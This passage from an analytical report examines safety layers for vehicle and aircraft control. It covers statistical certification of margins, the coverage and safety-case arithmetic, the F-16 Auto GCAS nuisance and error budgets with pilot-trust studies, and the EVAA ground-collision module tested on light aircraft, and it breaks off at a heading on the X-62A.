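A good record can still justify a smaller margin if someone measures the model's prediction errors. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) proposes a method in which a robot starts with a large margin that its designers know to be safe. After every step, the robot computes the error, which is how much less safe its new position is than its model predicted. Each smaller candidate margin has a score that starts at 1. In the paper's worked example, the score rises by 5% whenever the error stays within the candidate margin and falls by 45% whenever it doesn't. If the score reaches 20, the robot may adopt the smaller margin. The chance of reaching 20 is at most 5% if the error exceeds the candidate margin in 10% or more of steps.

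It takes 62 steps without an exceedance to get there, and a single exceedance cancels the gain from about 12 good steps. The robot can check the score after every step without weakening the result. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this, so a crew that reviews its record after every sortie and stops when the record looks good enough can easily mislead itself.

The method uses data from every approach, including those on which the driver brakes in time, because the sensor error and the delay can be measured on each one. Counting only crashes discards nearly all of this information. The worked example is lenient, since an error that exceeds the margin in almost 10% of steps does so far too often for an aircraft near the ground. By the same formula, showing that the error exceeds the margin in fewer than one step in 1,000 would take nearly 6,000 steps in which it never does. The certificate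 also describes only past conditions. Trakas and Lindemann's team set aside part of the permitted risk as a buffer in case conditions get worse, but somebody has to specify in advance how much worse they could get, which is hard before a war.

### Coverage and expected protection

The guarantee is all or nothing, but a fleet manager also wants to know how many accidents a layer will prevent if people use it imperfectly. If the fallback works whenever the monitor detects a danger, then:

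share of accidents prevented = detection rate × coverage

A layer that detects 99% of dangers but is on for only 60% of them prevents 59% of accidents, while one that detects 92% and is on for 97% prevents 89%. The more sensitive layer would have to be on for just over 90% of dangers to prevent as many.

So a layer that misses more dangers can protect better overall, but only if operators leave it on because it has fewer false trips, and the arithmetic can't show whether they do.

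Coverage is the share of dangers that arise while the layer is on, but the share of hours it is on is easier to measure. The two are equal only if dangers are spread evenly over those hours. Suppose a layer with 98% detection is on for 90% of flying hours. It prevents 88% of accidents if dangers are spread evenly, but only 49% if half of them fall in the 10% of hours when it is off. That difference raises the number of accidents from 12 to 51 per 100 dangers.

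More generally, if the layer is on for a share h of hours, and an hour with the layer off is r times as dangerous as an hour with it on, then:

coverage = h / [h + r(1 − h)]

With h at 90%, coverage is 75% when r is 3 and 50% when r is 9. A ninefold difference is plausible for ground collisions if pilots switch the layer off for low-level attacks and leave it on for the flight home. They would also have the most reason to switch it off during those attacks, because flying close to the ground causes more nuisance activations.

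Designers also sometimes inhibit a layer where it would do harm. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements for Auto GCAS prevent it from acting during landing and aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. These exclusions keep its coverage below 100% even if pilots never switch it off, but a fly-up during refuelling could itself cause an accident. Aircraft are also unlikely to hit the ground while refuelling, so inhibiting the layer then reduces coverage only slightly.

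One therefore can't calculate the protection lost from a switch-off rate measured in hours or vehicles without also knowing when the dangers occur. The same problem affects comparisons of accident rates. In the example where half of the dangers fall in the 10% of hours with the layer off, the accident rate per hour is 450 times as high in those hours as in the rest. The layer accounts for only a factor of 50, and the remaining factor of nine arises because pilots switched it off for the most dangerous flying. Using the raw comparison to measure the layer's effect would overstate it ninefold.

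### Safety cases that credit the layer

A *safety case* is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lost coverage weakens a safety case most when the case relies on the layer to justify using an unverified primary controller.

Suppose a neural network flies an aircraft into danger once every 1,000 hours, and the authorities accept one crash in 100,000 hours. A safety layer that stops 99% of the dangers barely meets that limit if it is always on. If it is off for only 1% of the dangers, the crash rate nearly doubles. If it is off for 40% of them, the aircraft crashes about every 2,500 hours, roughly 40 times the accepted rate.

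The more effective a safety layer is, the more the safety case depends on keeping it on. Suppose a layer stops 99.9% of dangers and just meets the authorities' limit of one crash in a million hours. If it is off when 1% of the dangers occur, the crash rate rises to about 11 in a million hours, and about 91% of those crashes happen with the layer off.

A human pilot who switches off Auto GCAS goes back to a risk that the Air Force had already accepted, because it flew F-16s for decades before fitting the system. An unverified network has no previously accepted level of risk to return to, which is a good reason for Hobbs and colleagues' warning that a safety layer should add to confidence in the primary controller rather than replace it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the layer's purpose as limiting the network's authority, so that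 the network may use its full performance only while the supporting assumptions hold. On that view, a switch that turns off the layer should also transfer control of the aircraft from the network to a human or a verified controller. A commander who wants the network's full performance will want the network on and the layer off, but that is the one combination for which the safety case provides no evidence.

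After a change, engineers may be able to reuse some of their earlier tests. Hobbs and colleagues describe *assume-guarantee contracts*, in which each component's guarantee becomes an assumption of the next. In the braking example, the sensor team guarantees an error of at most 5 metres, the computer team a delay of at most 0.5 seconds and the brake team a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². The monitor team assumes all of these and derives a trigger distance of 55 metres. Cutting that distance invalidates only the derivation, and the first three teams' tests remain valid. If the brakes wear out, they no longer pass the brake team's tests, so the 55-metre figure is no longer valid either.

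| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence that engineers must redo |
|---|---|---|
| The operator selects a less protective setting that engineers verified | Tests and proofs for that setting | The overall risk estimate, with the share of dangers met in that setting |
| Someone moves the threshold outside the verified range | Tests of the sensors, the delay and the fallback | The proof that the monitor acts early enough, and the rates of false trips and missed detections |
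| The operator switches the layer off for some tasks | Evidence about the layer while it is on | Coverage, and the safety of the primary controller on its own in those tasks |
| The system meets new terrain, loads, weather or an opponent | Checks that the software matches its design | The limits on error, delay and vehicle performance, and the margin derived from them |
| Engineers replace the primary controller | The proof of the layer | The estimate of how often the controller gets into danger |

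No real monitor detects every danger, so if the primary controller is replaced with a new network that gets into danger ten times as often, there will be about ten times as many accidents with the same safety layer. Replacing the controller is still supposed to be the easy case, because the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

Engineers also have to check that the layer and the primary controller won't fail together. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors and memory among the things such a safety case must examine. If both rely on one satellite receiver, jamming it can make the network act dangerously and, at the same time, keep the monitor from detecting the danger.

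*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a safety case up to date while the system is in use by attaching monitors to the assumptions that engineers made during design. When a monitor detects a violation, the software reopens the claim that relied on the assumption. An analysis then sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers decide whether each needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. So far the team has implemented only the design stage, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores, so the part that would deal with a widened threshold in service is still a proposal. The robot also avoids the problem in a different way, by ignoring its operator's commands when radiation is high.

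Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim a level of confidence that rises gradually while an indicator stays within its limit and drops at once when it doesn't. They tested this on simulated detection of traffic cones. The asymmetry is sensible, but the result depends on which indicator engineers choose. If engineers chose "no crash" for the car at the 45-metre setting, 200 approaches without a crash would give a belief of 99% under the method's basic formula for turning counts into belief. That is reasonable for the claim that the next approach will end safely, but far too high for the claim that the layer will stop the car when the driver doesn't. An indicator based on measured stopping distances would expose the problem within a few approaches.

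The number of activations is harder to interpret. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats frequent activation of a safety filter as a possible sign of shrinking margins, even when no single event is a failure. BMW also monitors activations in its automated cars. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a team works around the clock to analyse every emergency fallback carried out by a car in the fleet. An operator who sees the same rise in activations may conclude that the layer has become a nuisance and switch it off. The operator could be right, but only examining the individual activations would show whether the dangers were real.

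A layer that is switched off also stops counting violations, and the lower count can be mistaken for an improvement. To avoid this, engineers would have to treat "the layer is on and correctly set" as a separate assumption and continuously record whether it holds, along with where the vehicle was and what it was doing. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that runtime monitors usually report only whether a constraint was violated, without accounting for how often each situation occurs. If pilots switch a layer off mainly at low altitude, a record that omits the situation would show the share of flying hours when the layer was off, but not the share of dangerous situations.

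## Flight tests and pilot interviews: the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The engineers who developed Auto GCAS for the F-16 expected pilots to switch it off if it annoyed them, so they measured how early a recovery could begin without annoying them. They found that it could begin about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, and this margin became a limit on the combined errors of the system's maps, sensors and predictions. Researchers later interviewed test pilots and engineers and surveyed pilots in service, but learned much more about why pilots accept the system than about how often they switch it off.

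### Six warning systems before Auto GCAS

Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on automatic collision avoidance, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six different ground-collision warning systems before Auto GCAS. The magazine reports that these systems often warned pilots too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998), written while Auto GCAS was still experimental, also reported that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings or turned the systems off.

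According to Burns, the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed despite all six systems. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues) reports that a Pentagon safety council reached the same conclusion in 2005–06, when it made the business case for Auto GCAS.

The unchanged rate is consistent with annoyed pilots having switched off their warnings. But many of the same accidents would have happened with every system on, because an unconscious or disoriented pilot can't respond to a warning. Separating the two explanations would require a record of whether the warnings were on before each crash. Pilots probably did switch them off, since people close to the F-16 describe it so consistently. However, most of those people were working on the replacement, and they don't say how common the habit was.

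### Why preventing collisions came third

Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a set of NASA slides from 2009, lists the design criteria in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system may move the aircraft only if there is reasonable certainty that this won't make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot. Ordinary mission flying should produce no nuisance activations.
3. Prevent collisions.

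This order makes sense if interruptions lead pilots to switch the system off, though it is strange for a device meant to save lives. A fly-up at the wrong moment can also be fatal. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the pull-up could take the jet into the path of another aircraft.

Ranking the requirements in this order will leave some pilots unprotected. When the system's own checks indicate that its data may be unreliable, the top requirement keeps it from acting, even if the jet is about to hit the ground.

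### From terrain map to fly-up

The system repeats the following steps throughout a flight:

1. The navigation system fixes the jet's position on a digital terrain map, which the pilot loads before takeoff.
2. The software chooses an area of the map to search. The area can be a fan or a circle, and it depends on where the jet is and how it is manoeuvring.
3. The software divides that area into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band. This reduces a three-dimensional landscape to a single profile.
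4. It simulates a recovery from the jet's present state: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-G pull and a climb.
5. It adds buffers for uncertainty and compares the simulated path with the profile. If they touch, and the system's integrity checks find no fault, the autopilot flies the recovery.

The third step makes the system more conservative. It puts a hilltop off to one side into the profile as though it were straight ahead, so a pilot flying along a narrow valley could set off a recovery he doesn't need. The fourth step reduces conservatism, because an accurate simulation needs smaller buffers. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a reporter's account of a demonstration flight in the test aircraft around the time of trials in 1998, says the simulation allowed for the fuel burnt, the weight and drag of the weapons and the computer's delays.

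Earlier systems used height above the ground. Auto GCAS uses the *available reaction time*, which is how long the jet could delay its recovery and still clear the ground. A rough calculation shows why the change matters. It assumes a jet flying at 530 knots over flat ground, with its wings already level and the full 5-G pull beginning at once.

| Dive angle | Height the pull uses | Height lost if the pull starts 1.5 seconds later | Change in available reaction time from a 100-foot height error |
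|---|---|---|---|
| 55° | 2,500 feet | 1,100 feet | 0.14 seconds |
| 20° | 370 feet | 460 feet | 0.33 seconds |
| 5° | 25 feet | 120 feet | 1.3 seconds |

A system that acted at 500 feet would be about right for the 20-degree dive but far too late for the 55-degree dive, and it would constantly interrupt a pilot flying safely at 200 feet. The programme office for the F-22 fighter nevertheless chose a preset altitude. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it kept the automatic recovery but dropped the terrain scanning. That is probably more acceptable in an aircraft that seldom needs to fly low.

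### The nuisance test

To find out when a recovery is too early, the test team asked pilots to fly at terrain in many conditions and pull up by hand when they reached their comfort limit. After each run, the pilot rated how anxious he had been when he started to pull, so that the team could check his timing. If he had been unusually anxious, he had probably waited longer than he meant to, and if he had been calm, he may have pulled up sooner than he needed to.

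Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's available manoeuvring power. A timely one begins no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when an aggressive recovery would still miss the ground. That 1.5-second allowance is the *nuisance budget*. The team expected the same budget to apply to other aircraft, since the aggressive recovery already reflects what each aircraft can do.

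The two conditions are connected because a gentle recovery has to start earlier. In the 55-degree dive, a 3-G pull would take about 4,800 feet of altitude instead of 2,500, so the system would have to act about three seconds sooner, which alone is twice the nuisance budget.

Burns described the result differently, telling the magazine that pilots don't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. This can't be literally right for a steep dive, because a jet 1.5 seconds from impact in the 55-degree dive has 1,100 feet left and needs 2,500 to recover. Niedober and colleagues count back from the last possible recovery instead, which makes more sense.

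The date of the test is also uncertain. Niedober and colleagues date the flights to 1997, but the report they cite for the criteria is a 1996 one by K. Prosser. Either some of the flights took place earlier or one of the dates is wrong.

The test is based on the idea that a recovery can't interrupt a pilot who would already have pulled up. This depends on the comfort limit staying where the tests found it. The test pilots were diving at hills and were not under fire, and a pilot who badly wants to hit a target may be willing to wait longer. If his limit fell to half a second, a recovery that starts 0.8 seconds before the last possible moment would become a nuisance activation, so the same system could have nuisance activations in war even if it had none in peacetime.

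The 1.5-second limit also means that a warning system can't give pilots enough time to recover without sometimes annoying them. Niedober and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A warning that allows for this comes at least half a second earlier than the limit. The researchers conclude that designers have to automate the recovery. Their argument applies to pilots who fly as close to the ground as these did, and a pilot who normally keeps a greater distance may be glad of a warning several seconds ahead.

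### The error budget

The nuisance budget limits how inaccurate the system can be. Suppose the monitor's estimate of the available reaction time can be wrong by up to E seconds either way, and the system acts when its estimate falls to M seconds. The true time left is then between M − E and M + E.

- To be sure of acting in time, the system needs M − E ≥ 0.
- To be sure of avoiding a nuisance activation, it needs M + E ≤ 1.5.

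Both conditions can hold only if E is at most 0.75 seconds. If E were one second, the engineers would have to accept some recoveries that began up to half a second too early, up to half a second too late, or a mixture of the two.

Every source of error in the estimate uses up part of this budget. Niedober and colleagues list errors in the terrain map, the recovery model and the sensors that place the aircraft over the map. According to Skoog's slides, the first objective of the later flight tests was to measure these errors, and the tests were to collect separate measurements for navigation, terrain data and autopilot precision.

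The same map error matters much more in a shallow dive than in a steep one. An error of 100 feet changes the available reaction time by only 0.14 seconds in the 55-degree dive, but by 1.3 seconds in the 5-degree dive, enough to exceed the budget on its own. The system therefore has the most difficulty being both safe and unobtrusive in low, shallow flight, which is probably one reason the F-16 has a "min" mode with smaller buffers.

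Burns said her team designed the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of available reaction time remained. In the simplified formula, that gives an M of about 0.53 seconds and an E of about 0.28 seconds, well within the budget. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues give a figure of 1.5 seconds instead. They may have mistaken the limit for the actual setting. If Burns is right, a pilot would have to wait at least 0.7 seconds longer than the pilots in the nuisance test did before the system interrupted him.

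### Concessions to pilots

Pilots insisted on having the final say over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the autopilot at any time. According to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the tests changed their minds. Skoog, then the Air Force's test director for the aircraft, told the reporter that an override of only 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The engineers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery but let him pull harder. He still had the final say, because he could cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

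Pilots can pull harder than the system does, and this helped in its first save. The pilot was awake and added his own pull to the recovery, reaching 7 G. Air & Space Forces Magazine says he recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

The test version also let the pilot set the minimum height the system would enforce. With this set to 50 feet, the test pilot flew the reporter through desert mountains at about 200 feet and more than 500 knots, without a single nuisance activation. But for 30-degree dives at a mountainside, none of the team's pilots would use a setting below 100 feet. The "norm" and "min" modes in service give pilots a simpler choice, but a pilot who uses "min" for a low-level run and then attacks in a steep dive may likewise want a larger margin for the dive.

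To warn the pilot of a coming recovery, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the sides of the head-up display and move towards each other. The recovery begins when they touch. In the test version, the chevrons appeared five seconds beforehand. A recovery that early would fail the nuisance criterion, but a pilot can ignore a cue. The test pilot still switched the chevrons off for the low-level run because he found them distracting.

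*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the manoeuvre among the features that helped test pilots trust the system. The aircraft rolls to wings level and then pulls 5 G, as pilots learn to do in training. But the automatic version is much rougher. The test pilot told the reporter that the roll began faster than any pilot could command, and Skoog said pilots would bang their heads against the canopy. Pilots accepted this roughness because it let the system wait until the last moment.

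As a last concession, engineers made the system inactive in some situations. They excluded landing and refuelling, and added integrity checks that stop the system from acting on faulty data. Pilots may be less likely to switch off a system that has never reacted to a bad sensor reading, but the checks leave them unprotected when something else has already gone wrong.

In the 2023 crash in South Korea, described earlier, the same power failure gave the pilot a false horizon and disabled his ground collision avoidance system. A single fault can therefore disorient a pilot and disable the system, though one accident can't show how often this happens. If the two problems share a cause, the risk of flying without the system is higher than its failure rate alone would suggest.

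Auto GCAS's standby mode for landing can also leave a pilot unprotected. In December 2014 Captain William Dubois lost his bearings on a landing approach in the Middle East and died when his F-16 hit the ground. Another F-16 pilot, whom Auto GCAS had recently saved, wrote that the system might have prevented the crash if the Air Force had introduced it earlier. But the test version went into standby as soon as the pilot lowered the landing gear, so it probably wouldn't have acted if Dubois had already lowered his.

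### Test flights

Niedober and colleagues date the work to 1984, when the first version used a radar altimeter and covered only part of the F-16's flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres it can fly). The system gained digital terrain maps between 1990 and 1992. Until 1997 it existed only to support other tests on an experimental F-16, and a version for the full envelope flew in 1998. Airman Magazine's description of the system as fully functional in the early 1990s therefore seems overstated.

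By 1996 the American funding had run out, so the team looked for foreign partners and found Sweden, whose pilots routinely flew 100 feet above mountains and hit the ground about twice as often as American pilots. In the 1998 trials, the joint team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights. Some re-created fatal accidents, including one in which a pilot using night-vision goggles lost sight of the horizon. Others tested whether the system would interfere with normal missions.

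In his 2009 slides, Skoog reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. He also credits the system with preventing the loss of the test aircraft in 1995. The later programme made another 103 flights before handing the system over in 2010. An item in Air & Space Forces Magazine, apparently about the same campaign, gives 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries.

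The teams couldn't safely test the system against real ground with only a fraction of a second to spare. In one 1998 run, the system protected an artificial floor of 6,000 feet, and the jet levelled out 280 feet above it. The plan in Skoog's slides began with at least four seconds of available reaction time and reduced this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew reached its comfort limit. Engineers simulated each run first and used the flights to check the simulation. At least until the system entered service, the evidence that it works with less than a second to spare therefore came partly from a simulation that matched the flights well.

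The flights are stronger evidence about the fallback than about annoyance, since a test pilot who dives at a mountain to trigger the system isn't bothered when it activates. The runs in which nobody wanted a recovery are more relevant to annoyance. The later programme set aside blocks of flights to look for nuisance activations in both structured and unstructured flying, then carried out an operational assessment. But the pilots knew the system well and could end a run at any time.

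### Interviews with test pilots and engineers

Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots, 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65. All had flown with Auto GCAS, and their median experience working with it was 2.5 years. They filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews, which Lyons and colleagues say lasted 20 minutes to an hour.

Lyons and colleagues found that the most important reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. Other reasons were its performance in tests, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre. The pilots said Auto GCAS did not act sooner than they would have themselves, which was the aim of the nuisance budget.

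On a ten-level scale of automation, 65% of the pilots said they would be comfortable with level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Eleven pilots also marked on a graph how their trust in the system compared with its capability. They generally trusted it less than its capability deserved at first, and their trust later came close to matching its capability but remained slightly too low.

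Niedober and colleagues put similar questions to 15 engineers, 12 of whom also gave interviews. On the ten-level scale, 80% of the engineers chose level 7 for themselves, and 46% guessed that pilots would choose it too. Like the pilots, they ended up trusting the system slightly less than the ideal. One engineer, asked to mark how far pilots would trust it, drew two points, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. The distinction is useful because a pilot may switch off a system he fully expects to save him if he thinks it will spoil his attack.

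These studies provide little evidence of how ordinary pilots would behave. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had helped to develop the system and may have been biased in its favour, and that interviews can't establish cause and effect. Skoog is also a co-author of all three papers. All the interviews took place before pilots in ordinary squadrons had used the system, so the pilot who predicted that one false fly-up would make his colleagues switch it off was guessing how they would react.

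The interviews revealed reasons for disuse unrelated to false trips. Several pilots thought Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves. Some had heard that it didn't work, a claim based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. Others mistook a different system they had flown with for Auto GCAS. Changing these beliefs would take training or a convincing colleague rather than better thresholds. The test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it.

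Some senior people had a similar attitude. Koltai and colleagues came across the saying "CFIT weeds out the weak", where CFIT stands for controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground. On this view, good pilots don't crash, so a system that prevents crashes isn't worth paying for. Combat equipment also had funding priority over safety equipment, so supporters presented Auto GCAS as an improvement in both combat and safety.

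### Pilots in service

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots who, as a group, had no part in developing the system. It tested a model in which pilots use a technology more if they find it useful, and find it more useful if it is easy to use. Perceived usefulness was strongly related to usage, while ease of use was only moderately related to perceived usefulness.

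This fits the idea that pilots keep the system on if they think it helps them. But a survey records only what pilots say they do, so flight recorders would give better evidence. Pilots may also come to appreciate the system because they leave it on.

Only about 17 of the 142 surveyed pilots (12%) had ever experienced an activation. The rest must have formed their opinion from training, from colleagues or from flying without being interrupted. Test pilots had about eleven automatic recoveries per hour in the later test programme. Operational pilots can't build trust through that kind of repetition, and they also have few chances to lose it through false fly-ups. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how pilots react to false fly-ups.

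The contrast with the six earlier systems is the best support for the designers' reasoning. Pilots reportedly ignored or switched off systems that warned too early, and they seem to have accepted one that waits. But Auto GCAS differs in more than its timing. It can also save an unconscious pilot, which no warning can do, so pilots might have tolerated more false trips from it than from the earlier systems. Because the designers removed most of the nuisance activations before the system entered service, there is little evidence about how many false trips pilots would have tolerated.

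Lyons and colleagues say that Auto GCAS was meant to prevent up to 98% of past incidents of the kind it was designed for. That figure describes what the system could have done for aircraft without it. It applies to future flights only if the system is on and working and future accidents resemble past ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory's count of saves in service can't confirm or refute the 98%.

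The first save provides some evidence about attacks on ground targets, when pilots have the most reason to dislike interruptions. In November 2014, within about two months of the system's introduction, a pilot was making a steep strafing attack (firing the jet's gun at a target on the ground). He had left the system on, and it recovered the jet at what Burns called "the very last possible second". The second save came less than two months later, on a training flight over the Mediterranean.

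In the same month as the first save, Matthew LaCourse, a retired officer working as a contract pilot, became disoriented and died when his F-16 hit the Gulf of Mexico. The Air Force had begun fitting Auto GCAS only that September, and only to later models. Earlier F-16s had analog flight control computers with no software to update, so they needed new hardware first.

### Pilots who trust the system too much

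Trust can also make pilots take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto GCAS would change the way they fly, and one said he had flown lower and more comfortably with it. Three people are too few to estimate how common this is, and these test pilots had unusual confidence in the system. But the reaction is plausible, because fighter pilots train to use every advantage they have.

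The chevrons show how close the jet is to an automatic recovery, which may encourage a pilot to use them to judge how much lower he can safely go. Developmental test pilots generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots wanted them on because they let a pilot make his own recovery before the system does.

Koltai and colleagues worry that pilots will misuse Auto GCAS as a combat tool. Its supporters may have added to this risk by presenting it partly as an improvement for combat.

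The harm from bolder flying depends on how often the system is on when pilots get into danger. If the system prevents 98% of collisions when it is on, and it is always on, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often to cancel out its benefit. If it is on for 90% of dangers, and pilots fly just as boldly when it is off, about 8.5 times as often would be enough. At 50%, about twice as often would be enough. Bolder flying is therefore most harmful among pilots who come to rely on the system and then switch it off or lose it through a fault.

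Koltai and colleagues proposed an experiment that could measure part of this effect. Pilots would fly a simulator with Auto GCAS, some with the chevrons and some without, and the researchers would compare how far each group changed its altitude from a baseline.

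## Flight tests of less intrusive safety layers

Auto GCAS avoids annoying pilots mainly by waiting until the last moment, which works because an F-16 can pull 5 G. A light aircraft can't pull nearly as hard, and even in a fighter, the recovery takes the controls from the pilot abruptly. Engineers have since given a safety layer for light aircraft several escape routes so that it can wait longer before acting. On a modified F-16, they have flown a layer that corrects the pilot's commands gradually. Both groups hope to intervene less without reducing protection, but intervening less can mean several things, such as acting later or correcting more gradually.

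### Four measures of intrusiveness

An engineer can count a safety layer's activations or add up how long they last. She can measure the size of the correction, ‖u_des − u‖, which is the gap between the pilot's command and the one the aircraft received. She can also measure the time left before the last possible recovery, as the F-16 team did with its 1.5-second criterion. To measure how conservative the layer is, she can compare the safe set it enforces with all the states that are in fact safe.

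A design can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. A gentler correction has to start earlier. A larger safe set reduces the number of activations, but the remaining ones come later and need the fallback's full strength. A layer that trims every command in a flight by 2% activates only once but stays active throughout.

### Three escape routes for a light aircraft

NASA adapted the fighter's collision-avoidance algorithms for small drones and then built them into a software framework, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored two evaluations of EVAA's ground-collision module. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports the University of Tulsa's evaluation, which used simulation and recorded traffic. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System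 Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes how the company Blackbird Aerospace flew the module in a real aircraft.

Autopilots in small aircraft generally command less than 2 G, so a recovery that only pulls up has to begin early. But a slow aircraft can also turn away from a hill, because it needs less room to turn. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is V²/(g tan φ). At 45 degrees of bank, a light aircraft flying at 100 knots needs a radius of about 270 metres, while a jet at 530 knots needs about 7.6 kilometres.

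The module therefore continuously predicts three recoveries: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb and a climbing turn to the right. It acts only when the last of them is about to become impossible. If the aircraft could delay these recoveries by t_L, t_C and t_R seconds, then:

available reaction time = max(t_L, t_C, t_R)

The safe set contains every state from which at least one of the three recoveries works. Adding an escape route can enlarge this set but not shrink it, so the layer can intervene less without reducing protection if its predictions are right. LeClair and colleagues report that in early flight tests the extra routes made it practical to use much gentler recoveries than engineers had expected.

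By the time the layer acts, two of its three recovery routes are no longer available, so its path predictions matter more than they would with a single route. Hook and colleagues tested the module by simulating over 60,000 combinations of speed, attitude, wind, terrain and map error for a Cessna 172, a common training aircraft. It prevented a collision in 98.45% of them. Many of the failures occurred close to stalling speed over very mountainous terrain. The path predictions were least accurate in left turns, and left-turning recoveries failed 3.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% for right-turning ones.

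These figures are probably optimistic for real aircraft, because the researchers tuned the prediction software to the same simulated Cessna it then had to protect.

### Nuisance activations in recorded flights

To estimate how often the module would interrupt ordinary flying, Hook's team used the position reports that aircraft broadcast about once a second. They took four months of reports from Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles, reconstructed details such as bank angle from successive positions, and ran the module on the reconstructed flights. In 3,377 hours of flying, it would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour. It would have activated at least once on about 34% of the 8,241 flights.

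It would have been worse without a feature that inhibits the module inside a rectangle around each known runway. The researchers ran one month's flights both ways:

| 2,318 flights in March 2021 | Runway inhibition off | Runway inhibition on |
|---|---|---|
| Total activations | 3,482 | 1,819 |
| Flights with at least one activation | 60% | 34% |
| Flights with five or more | 7% | 4% |

Most of the remaining activations happened near runways but just outside the rectangles. Student pilots caused many of them by practising "touch-and-go" landings, in which the aircraft takes off again without stopping. An automatic manoeuvre at that height could itself be dangerous. Hook and colleagues suggest inhibiting the module within a set distance of any airstrip instead. That would remove many nuisance activations but, unlike adding an escape route, would leave pilots unprotected against descending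 into a hill close to the airport.

Hook and colleagues describe all 34% of these flights as having "unrequired" activations, which overstates the problem somewhat. Their own review of individual flights found that some activations were warranted, for example during practice emergency landings away from any runway. Others came from faulty altitude reports or from satellite positions that wrongly placed the aircraft beside the runway. The reconstruction also ignored wind.

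It may be possible to reduce nuisance activations without giving up protection. In the collision simulations, most activations came while the aircraft was still comfortably above the ground, so the module could probably have waited longer. The researchers recommend further tuning, and repeating both tests afterwards would show whether protection stays near 98% as the interruptions fall.

### Light-aircraft flights

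Blackbird connected the module to a commercially available autopilot and autothrottle and flew 53 sorties totaling 61.3 hours. Some flights re-created real accidents, and in these the system avoided the terrain. LeClair and colleagues describe the system as "low nuisance" in cruise, at 500 feet above the ground, and around airports. They also mention finding critical deficiencies in the software and refer readers to a separate technical report for details.

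At the rate found in the Van Nuys recordings, 61.3 hours of flying would have produced about 120 activations, too many to be called low nuisance. The two evaluations used different software versions, and the flight tests used real sensor readings instead of reconstructed ones. Test crews also fly differently from students practising landings.

LeClair and colleagues propose a limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. A private pilot who flew 100 hours a year in those conditions would expect one a decade. For aircraft that fly continuously at the minimum permitted clearance, they would allow one every ten hours. The stricter limit is hard to demonstrate with test flights alone. Even if Blackbird's crew had no nuisance activations in 61.3 hours, that would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one every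 20 hours. Demonstrating one per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation. The Van Nuys recordings cover that much flying, but nobody on board felt an interruption, so the recordings can't show how pilots would have reacted.

Unneeded interventions can also cause crashes. LeClair and colleagues therefore judge a layer by its *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = (N + U + I) / C

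C is the number of collisions expected without the layer. N counts collisions outside the layer's scope, such as those that happen while it is inhibited for landing. U counts collisions the layer tries and fails to prevent, and I counts those it causes. If C is 100, N is 10, U is 2 and I is 3, the ratio (N + U + I)/C is 0.15, so the layer prevents a net 85% of collisions. If engineers eliminated the three collisions the layer causes, the ratio would fall to 0.12, even though the layer was no better at avoiding terrain. Intervening less can therefore improve protection if the interventions removed are erroneous. But enlarging the zone where the layer is inhibited moves collisions into N and may raise the ratio.

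### Gradual correction on the X-62A VISTA

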